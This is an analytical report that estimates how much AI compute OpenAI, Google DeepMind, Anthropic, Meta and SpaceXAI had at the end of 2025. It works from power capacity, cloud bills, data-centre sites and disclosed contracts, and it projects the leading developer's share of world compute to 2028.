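To forecast one company's compute from world totals, analysts must estimate how much of the total that company can use. Few AI developers publish how many chips they run, so analysts rely on other information, such as the power a company's data centres draw, its bill for rented computing, the sites it occupies, or the number of chips its parent company owns. Epoch AI has used all four kinds of evidence to estimate how much compute five large American developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI was probably the leading developer at that date, though Google DeepMind may have had more compute.

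### From OpenAI's power to its chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) describes a January 2026 blog post in which Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, reported that capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

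To convert power into H100e, an analyst needs to know which chips were using it. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips and keeps them for several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier.

The next input is the power each chip needs. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and networking and other computing equipment add about 14%:

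1,275 W × 1.14 ≈ 1,453 W per H100, or 688 H100e per megawatt

A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt can power 1,210 H100e of GB200s but only about 340 H100e of A100s.

The table builds up the fleet year by year. The chip shares are approximate and follow from the totals and the fleet mix that Epoch AI published.

| Period | Power added | Chips, by share of power | H100e per megawatt | H100e added | Fleet at the end |
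|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | 200 MW | half A100, half H100 | 514 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | all H100 and H200 | 688 | 275,000 | 378,000 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 32% H100 and H200, 68% Blackwell | 1,043 | 1,356,000 | 1,734,000 |

The last total is within 1% of Epoch AI's median of 1.74 million. OpenAI's compute rose 17-fold in two years while its power rose only about 9.5-fold, because each new generation of chips did more computation per watt.

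Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Rounding contributes little to it, because an error of 50 megawatts is 25% of a published 0.2 gigawatts but less than 3% of 1.9 gigawatts. The allowance for other equipment matters more. If it were 35% instead of 14%, the same power would support 16% fewer chips. The delay between sale and first use also matters, because a longer delay means that OpenAI's 2025 additions included more H100s and fewer Blackwells. Over the range of delays that Epoch AI considers, from half a quarter to two quarters, the result moves by about 16% in either direction.

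The largest risk to the estimate is that OpenAI was reporting the power of whole buildings. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. If so, the estimate could fall to just over a million H100e.

### The same fleet from its cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for a year, while a chip count applies to one date, so an analyst first has to estimate the rate of spending at the end of the year. The bill grew 2.4-fold. If it grew steadily, OpenAI was spending at an annual rate of about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. The rest is a division:

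**H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

At $1.70 an hour each, $24.4 billion pays for 1.64 million H100e for a year, which is Epoch AI's median for this method. This estimate is 6% below the one based on power.

The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The spending method's interval is wide, at 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e, and Epoch AI interpreted OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that fits the spending better. That interpretation still seems right. With only a million H100e, OpenAI would have been paying almost $2.80 an hour for each, while an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour on three-year contracts.

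For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Rounding can't explain the gap, since it could change the figure of 0.6 gigawatts by only 8%, but old contracts at higher prices might. At a spending rate of $10.2 billion a year, 506,000 H100e implies a price of $2.30 an hour and 384,000 implies $3.03. Rents for an H100 were about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024, so the two methods would agree if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices for most of its fleet. Alternatively, OpenAI's spending may have grown slowly in late 2024 and then sped up. The annual rate at the turn of the year would then have been lower than $10.2 billion and would have paid for fewer chips.

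The two methods probably agree for 2025 because old contracts mattered much less than they had a year earlier. OpenAI added nearly four-fifths of its compute during 2025 and presumably paid recent prices for it.

Epoch AI uses the power figures for both years because they describe a particular date and need fewer assumptions. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method, but only 3.2-fold by the spending method. Dean's estimate of 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 falls between the two methods' estimates for that date.

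### Anthropic: a rival's estimate and a smaller bill

Anthropic has not published its power capacity for 2025. The best available number comes from its competitor OpenAI, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and itself at 1.9 in a memo described in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that Anthropic was well behind, so it had a reason to choose a low number.

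Epoch AI takes 1.4 gigawatts as its central estimate but allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9. It can't use OpenAI's mix of chips for the conversion, because Anthropic also rents Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPUs. A megawatt of Trainium2 comes to about 754 H100e, and a megawatt of the Nvidia chips and TPUs to about 977. If Trainium2 used 52% of the power, then

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

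The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. Most of its width comes from uncertainty about the power figure, since even raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a smaller fleet than the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo. The bill was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. Bias in the memo doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, which would make the gap smaller.

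Anthropic's spending rose late in 2025, which is part of the answer. Its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing lets us follow the spending through the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months. For the full year, Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the expense was 160% of revenue, which works out at $7.3 billion. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2026. The other quarters follow by subtraction.

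| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $2.3 billion (an average of $1.2 billion a quarter) |
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $3.0 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

Spending in the quarters on either side of New Year averages about $3.2 billion, an annual rate of $12.7 billion. That is 52% of OpenAI's estimated rate at the same date, compared with 42% for the year as a whole. But 1.19 million H100e is 68% of OpenAI's fleet, so higher spending late in the year explains well under half of the gap between the shares of spending and compute.

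Cheaper chips could account for the rest. A fleet of 1.19 million H100e that costs $12.7 billion a year works out to $1.22 per H100e-hour, 28% less than the $1.70 that fits OpenAI's bill. This is believable for a company that relies heavily on Trainium2 and TPUs. At the $1.30 to $1.60 in SemiAnalysis's survey, the same money would pay for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. So the true number may be somewhat lower than Epoch AI's median, although the estimates based on spending are well within its interval.

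### Counting known data centres

A third way to estimate Anthropic's compute is to add up the capacity of the sites it occupies. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 470,000 H100e. Amazon also has a data centre in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, which at least one industry analyst thinks is for Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at the two campuses.

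This method gives a minimum, because a company that rents from several clouds also uses chips in buildings that no one has linked to it. Anthropic was renting many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of about a million chips is consistent with the count at the two campuses. The count also makes the Trainium2 share in the power calculation more credible. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, so if half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts went to these chips, it was using 58% of them. That share is reasonable because Anthropic was by far Amazon's largest outside customer for Trainium.

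Counting sites works best for a company that owns a few huge ones, such as SpaceXAI. Its two Colossus campuses near Memphis had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, out of an estimated company total of 615,000 to 635,000.

### Google DeepMind: part of a parent's fleet

Google doesn't publish how much of its fleet DeepMind uses. Epoch AI starts with its estimate that Google had bought 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million H100e of TPUs by the end of 2025, or just under 5 million in all. It assumes that 69% of this was running, which leaves 3.42 million H100e.

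The next step is to divide the running chips among Google's businesses. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Cloud rents chips to other companies, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the Cloud half, and that DeepMind's research and its consumer products used 57% of the other half:

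0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying 46% to 3.42 million gives about 1.58 million H100e, allowing for rounding.

The two guesses have some support. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and that Anthropic served all its customers with fewer than a million H100e. Business use of Gemini therefore probably needed fewer than a million too, which is under half of Cloud's compute. The main evidence for the other half of the fleet is an item in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, that consists mostly of shared AI research. This item was $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Since Google pays much less for each unit of compute, DeepMind could have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI. But Google also needs its chips for many other things, including search, maps, translation and an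 advertising business about as large as Meta's.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because if Cloud has half, only about 10% remains for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else. One of the figures may be wrong, or they may measure different things, since it isn't clear whether Ashkenazi was dividing up power, money or computing speed.

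Because there is so little evidence, Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about DeepMind's share of the running fleet, which could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 1.1 to 2.3 million.

Which company comes first depends on the assumed delay. The world figure of 16 million running H100e implies that 80% of all chips sold were in use. If 80% of Google's chips were also in use, DeepMind would have had about 1.83 million H100e, more than OpenAI.

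The same method gives about 1.0 million H100e for Meta Superintelligence Labs. This assumes, as a rough guess, that the lab gets half of Meta's running chips and that systems for choosing posts and advertisements get most of the rest.

### OpenAI's share of the world

The table divides these estimates by the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It also divides them by the number running by then, which was 16 million if the deployment lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two.

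| Developer | Million H100e (90% interval) | Share of 20 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.15 | 31% | 38% | 51% |

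OpenAI's share ranges from 9% to 15% even though its own compute is the same in every column. The 9% is too low because the 20 million includes chips that weren't yet running.

The 15% is probably too high, because a two-quarter delay that shrinks the world's running stock to 12 million H100e would also leave OpenAI with fewer Blackwells. In Epoch AI's model, that reduces OpenAI's compute by about 17%, to 1.45 million H100e, or 12% of the world's stock. With a delay of only half a quarter, OpenAI would have about 2 million H100e out of roughly 18 million, or 11%. The share therefore changes little if the same delay applies to both numbers, and 11% or 12% is a more reliable estimate than the full range suggests.

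The same two-quarter delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer running chips, and the five developers' combined share of the world's running compute would be about 45% instead of 51%. Either way, a large part of the world's AI compute was outside these companies' AI laboratories.

Uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet now affects its estimated share more than the choice of world total does. With the world stock fixed at 16 million, the interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI's fleet gives a share of 8% to 14%.

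### Models that run on a cloud company's chips

Many customers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud company. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's. It's debatable whether this compute counts as the developer's, because the chips run the developer's models but the developer may be unable to switch them to research.

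Epoch AI's estimates follow each company's accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for chips that other companies use to serve their models. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and before 2026 it booked only 20% of the revenue. The estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI therefore probably leaves those chips out. Counting them could add as much as 25%, according to Epoch AI's documentation, though its earlier analysis from May 2026 gave an upper bound of 50%. Anthropic pays for such chips and books all of the revenue, so its estimate of 1.19 million H100e includes them.

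To estimate how much of Anthropic's compute this is, Epoch AI starts from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners in 2025 as their share of revenue. The partners are said to receive about half of the gross margin. If the margin is between 40% and 80%, they receive 20% to 40% of each sale, and total sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, so these sales would account for about 10% of all its compute. At the top of the sales range, the share would be closer to 20%.

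The different treatment makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it was. Anthropic's published estimate of 1.19 million is 68% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. Removing the cloud-served chips from Anthropic's total lowers it to about 1.07 million, or 62% of OpenAI's. If we instead add Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total at the full 25%, that total rises to 2.18 million and Anthropic's share of it is 55%.

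The narrower count covers the chips a developer can reassign, so it is better for forecasting research and training, while the wider count is better for judging how much of the world's compute runs a company's models. On the wider count, OpenAI's models could have been using nearly 14% of the 16 million running H100e at the end of 2025. The difference between the counts may have grown since then. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that applying its own accounting rules would reduce Anthropic's $30 billion of annualised revenue by about $8 billion, which suggests that more than a quarter of Anthropic's sales were then going through cloud companies.

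### What the companies have revealed about 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a figure for the capacity it has running in 2026. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has come closest, reporting 1.0 gigawatts of compute as of 31 March. But that figure covers what SpaceX owns, and in May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI.

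OpenAI's announcements are easy to misread because they can include capacity that isn't running yet. In April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) clarifies that these are signed contracts. The contracts cover more than five times the capacity OpenAI had running a few months earlier.

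Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Texas campus at about 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts of IT power, roughly twice the compute it had in May. This one site has almost 60% as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. We can't work out OpenAI's total for 2026 from this site alone, because OpenAI also rents compute from Microsoft, CoreWeave and others.

Anthropic's spending is the best current evidence of how much compute it uses, but it now needs more careful interpretation. Its third-quarter expense of $9.9 billion equals $39.5 billion a year. At $1.22 per H100e-hour, the price that fits the end of 2025, this would pay for 3.7 million H100e. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about half of the quarter's expense went on short-term compute, which Sacra notes was more expensive than usual.

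A separate deal gives some idea of how expensive the short-term compute may have been. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. That is $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic paid a similar price for its $5 billion of short-term compute, that money covered only about 500,000 H100e. The other $4.9 billion, at the old price, covered about 1.8 million. The total would be 2.3 million H100e, more than a third below the first estimate. Both figures are averages for the quarter, so Anthropic probably had more by the end of September.

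## Projecting the leading developer's share

A developer's share of world compute rises only while its own compute grows faster than everyone's together:

**growth in share = growth in the developer's compute ÷ growth in the world's compute**

In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold and the world's running compute about 3.2-fold. OpenAI's share therefore grew 1.4-fold, from just under 8% to 11%. A projection to 2028 depends on how long a developer's compute can keep growing that much faster than the world's, and on whether OpenAI will still be the largest developer.

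### Dean's path to 15–20%

Dean projects that the leading company's share of world AI compute will grow about 1.5-fold a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. In this projection, the company's annualised revenue reaches $50 billion by the end of 2026, which lets it pay for far more chips, and its investors build data centres for it. Microsoft's share of the world's chips rises from 13% to 18% because of OpenAI, and Amazon's rises to 18% partly because of Anthropic. The leading company also starts building its own data centres in late 2026, spending about $90 billion for 6% of the world's compute. Smaller buyers have less reason to expand this fast, so their shares fall.

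The table shows who uses the compute in Dean's projection. "AI development" means work towards general-purpose AI, as opposed to uses such as choosing advertisements.

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | Reason for the 2027 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | Assumed leader; Microsoft builds for it and it builds for itself |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | Amazon builds for it |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 12% | Uses all the chips it owns |
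| Google, AI development | 6% | 16% | Gets 90% of Google's chips, up from 30% |
| Meta, AI development | 4% | 6% | Gets 80% of Meta's chips, up from 30% |
| China, AI development | 2–3% | 12% | Gets 90% of China's chips |
| Rest of the United States | 23% | 11% | Crowded out |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% | Crowded out |

Dean estimates OpenAI's 2024 figure from its reported computing costs and xAI's from a known cluster of 200,000 H100s. The 2024 figures for Google and Meta are weaker because the 30% is an assumption. The 2027 figures are all judgements. Dean gives reasons for the direction of each change but no formula for turning revenue into a share, so another forecaster could start from the same reasons and reach 12% or 30% for OpenAI.

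The 2027 shares also add up to 105% when they include Google's, Meta's and China's other uses. The table leaves out these uses, which shrink from about 35% of the world's compute to about 6%. Part of the excess over 100% comes from xAI, which uses 12% of the world's compute in this part of the forecast but owns only 9% in the part on owners.

In Dean's numbers, the rest of the United States is crowded out only in relative terms. Its compute grows from about 2 million H100e to 11 million, but its share halves because the world total grows twelvefold.

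The 5% starting point is probably too low, because only about 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2024. That puts OpenAI's share at 8% or 9%. To get from 8% to 15–20% in three years, the share would have to grow 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold.

### Why the rise has to slow

The leading developer's share of compute can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially the way a compute stock can while factories make enough chips. If the share kept growing 1.5-fold a year from Dean's 5%, it would reach 25% at the end of 2028, 57% at the end of 2030 and 100% in the middle of 2032.

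The trouble starts well before that, because the developer is part of the world it is outgrowing. If s is its share at the start of the year, then

**world growth = s × developer's growth + (1 − s) × everyone else's growth**

The larger s becomes, the more the other users have to slow down for the world total to stay on its path.

In what Epoch AI calls a naive example, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, about what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33-fold a year. It doubles to 40% in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33 ≈ 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and reaches 80% in 4.8 years.

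In the table, the second and third columns work through this example. The last two replace the constant growth with a logistic curve, which rises at the same rate in the first year and then levels off towards a ceiling. On such a curve, the quantity that grows by a constant factor is

share ÷ (ceiling − share)

The factor is 1.45 a year for a ceiling of 100% and 1.71 for a ceiling of 50%.

| Year | Share at constant growth | Growth left for everyone else that year | Share, levelling towards 100% | Share, levelling towards 50% |
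|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.75-fold | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.64-fold | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 2.45-fold | 43% | 39% |
| 4 | 63% | 2.10-fold | 53% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 1.28-fold | 62% | 45% |

In the sixth year of constant growth, the two developers would need more chips than the world has. Well before then, the companies that rent them chips would have to nearly stop adding chips for other customers.

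The choice of curve hardly matters for the first two years, because the three shares differ by only three percentage points, much less than the uncertainty about the starting share. By the third year (the end of 2028 if year 0 is the end of 2025), they range from 39% to 47%. A forecaster who only needs a figure for 2027 can therefore ignore the ceiling and focus on the growth rates.

The 50% ceiling is closer to how the industry looks today. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute, and at least a tenth is in China. That leaves roughly 55% for everyone else, and other companies will keep using some of it. The ceiling isn't firm, though, because Google rents many of its chips to Anthropic.

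On either levelling curve, the two developers' compute growth has to slow unless world production speeds up. If the world's compute keeps tripling, theirs grows 3.5-fold in the fifth year with the higher ceiling and 3.2-fold with the lower one. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders can no longer gain share, quadrupling their compute every year would require capex to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

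### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI has given more forward-looking figures than its rivals. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 as an example, which would mean capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

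If OpenAI reached 5.5 gigawatts, it would have added 3.6 gigawatts in 2026. If most of that went to Blackwell chips, which provide about 1,150 H100e per megawatt, its total would be about 5.9 million H100e, or 15% of the roughly 40 million likely to be running worldwide.

The budget suggests a somewhat smaller fleet. If OpenAI's spending rises steadily through 2026 and totals $50 billion, its annual rate at the end of December will be about $82 billion. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price that fitted its 2025 bill, that pays for 5.5 million H100e, or 14% of the world's running compute. If the 30% rise in rents in early 2026 applied to its whole fleet, the money would cover only 4.3 million H100e, or 11%, and its share would not have risen during the year. Long contracts at older prices make that unlikely, so 13% or 14% seems the best estimate for the end of 2026.

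If new chips provide 1,250 to 1,800 H100e per megawatt (the same 550 to 800 watts per H100e used to check the world's power needs), growing from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts would bring OpenAI to between 14 and 18 million H100e by the end of 2027. If "low double-digit" means 10 gigawatts, the range is 12 to 14 million. If world sales grow 2.2-fold, as the packaging plans imply, about 100 million H100e would be in operation by then. OpenAI's share would therefore be between 12% and 18%, which overlaps the lower half of Dean's range.

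The published goals are harder to reconcile after 2027 because they imply much slower growth. OpenAI reportedly aims for 30 gigawatts by 2030. To go from 12 to 30 gigawatts in three years, its capacity would need to grow only 1.36-fold a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 16 gigawatts at the end of 2028. If world production still grew 1.9-fold that year, OpenAI's share would fall to between 10% and 13%.

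That is probably too low. Companies set distant targets cautiously when they need outside money to meet them, and OpenAI reached its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States ahead of schedule. Its spending plans also suggest a higher figure. OODA Loop's *An inside look at OpenAI and Anthropic's finances ahead of their IPOs* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing for research alone in 2028. At $1.00 to $1.70 per H100e-hour, this would pay for 8 to 14 million H100e, or 5% to 9% of the roughly 150 million likely to be running on average that year. The chips that serve customers would add to this share.

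### Anthropic's spending and its commitments

Anthropic started from a smaller base than OpenAI, and its compute spending has been growing faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) traces that spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The best guide to the next year is what Anthropic has already promised to pay. It disclosed its contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended in November. Press reports of the total differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because Anthropic kept signing deals and partly because the reports count different things.

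The Information's September total was $517 billion, which *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) compares with $750 billion for OpenAI. The other totals come from the filing or a draft of it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives one figure with chip leases and one without, while Forlini adds up a different set of deals. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives the $800 billion total. The smallest figure, from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), covers only guaranteed minimums. The largest, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), comes from the 10 November amendment.

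| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), due even if Anthropic leaves the capacity unused |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including up to $120.5 billion from SpaceXAI that either side can end early |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity arriving in 2028–2031 |
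| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | TPU and GPU contracts together |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, running to 2045 |

Up to $150 billion of the $750 billion was still in negotiation when the figure first appeared in the draft, according to *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026). By the time of the public filing, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had committed to buy TPU capacity at an estimated cost of up to $150 billion, but it left that estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

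The payment schedule is more useful for estimating a share in 2027 or 2028 than these totals, which help little because half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. It spent about $21.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the previous twelve months, so its existing commitments alone would roughly triple its annual spending.

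With $70.7 billion, Anthropic could pay for an average of 6.6 million H100e over the year at $1.22 per H100e-hour, the price that fitted its fleet at the end of 2025. It could pay for 4.1 million at about $1.96, which allows for expensive short-term compute. The world should have about 52 million H100e running halfway through that year, so Anthropic's share would be between 8% and 13%, up from 7% at the end of 2025.

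### From a contract to running chips

Even the firmest of these contracts guarantee payment better than they guarantee capacity. Zinner finds that Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. But Sean notes that the buyer pays only as suppliers deliver capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, the chips and the payments are also delayed by a year, while the headline total stays the same.

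The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to leave. They will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, compares the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter with the $5.03 billion SpaceX received from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If these are mostly the same payments, about half of Anthropic's compute bill that quarter was for chips it could lose by the end of May 2027.

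Anthropic might also choose to give up its SpaceXAI contracts. Its filing describes a plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceXAI contracts first. A cancellation wouldn't change the world total, because the chips would go back to SpaceXAI or to another tenant. Anthropic's share would fall, and another developer's would probably rise.

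These contracts have also grown quickly. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the SpaceX deal disclosed in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, and within half a year the planned payments were two and a half times as large. Treating the May contract as the limit would have led to a large underestimate.

Other deals are conditional. In the 2 November amendment, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total at the time came from arrangements that someone could terminate or that needed a supplier to find financing, buildings or permits first. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so conditional deals add little risk to a forecast for mid-2027 but a lot to one for 2028.

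Capacity also arrives gradually. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, but the target for 2026 was 1 gigawatt. According to InterCapital, Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs for Anthropic from 2027 through 2031. If deliveries are spread evenly, only about 1.4 gigawatts would arrive by the end of 2028. Broadcom's forecast that its AI chip revenue will double in 2027 supports a faster start, but the forecast doesn't separate Anthropic from other customers.

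For the sites it leases itself, which it calls Anthropic Direct, the company commits to the building early and delays ordering chips until it knows more about its needs. A signed data centre lease can therefore be good evidence of the company's power capacity but poor evidence of its compute in H100e.

All of these problems make contracts overstate future compute, but contracts can also understate it because they leave out deals a company has yet to sign. Anthropic's commitments come to $70.7 billion in the first year and then average about $117 billion a year to the end of 2030. These commitments alone would mean that its growth nearly stops after 2027, but Anthropic will probably sign further deals for those years.

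Anthropic has also tended to commit cautiously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. OpenAI called this a miscalculation in its investor memo, writing that the caution looked "more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute suggests that OpenAI was at least partly right. Because Anthropic plans this way, its unconditional commitments are closer to a minimum than to a central forecast, at least for the next year.

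### Which company will lead

Dean assumes for illustration that OpenAI is still the leading company in 2027. That is reasonable, but Anthropic could overtake OpenAI. If OpenAI's spending rises steadily through 2026 and totals $50 billion, its annualized rate in the third quarter is about $55 billion, compared with $39.5 billion for Anthropic. If OpenAI's spending then triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples, Anthropic's would pass OpenAI's around October 2027. Anthropic's compute could pass OpenAI's earlier, because Trainium and TPUs are cheaper per H100e than Nvidia's chips, or later, because Anthropic has been paying a lot for short-term capacity.

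There is roughly a 40% chance that Google DeepMind already had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, assuming the errors in Epoch AI's estimates for the two companies are independent.

This uncertainty raises the expected size of the leader's fleet. Any of several companies could have more compute than expected and turn out to be the leader, so the largest fleet tends to be bigger than the median estimate for any one company. If the errors are again assumed to be independent, Epoch AI's intervals for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta give a median of about 1.9 million H100e for the largest fleet. That is 8% more than OpenAI's median and raises the leader's share of the world's running compute from 11% to 12%.

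The gap between the leader's median share and that of any one company grows as forecasts get less certain. Suppose three companies each have a median share of 15% in 2028, with a 90% interval from 10% to 22.5%. The median for the largest of the three is then about 18%. A forecaster who projects only OpenAI will therefore tend to underestimate the leading developer's share. Similarly, using a projection for "the leader" as a forecast for OpenAI will tend to overestimate OpenAI's share, since its own median should be lower.

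For the same reason, a growth rate should consistently describe either one company or whichever company leads. If OpenAI leads in 2025 and Anthropic leads in 2028, the leader's compute grows by a factor of Anthropic's 2028 total divided by OpenAI's 2025 total. Anthropic's own compute grows faster than that because its 2025 total was smaller than OpenAI's.

### How concentrated compute could become

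Revenue is the strongest reason to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to gain a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. At least one of them must therefore have passed the $50 billion that Dean expected the leader to reach by the end of 2026. They can use that revenue to outbid most other renters, and Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of the year's higher compute rents.

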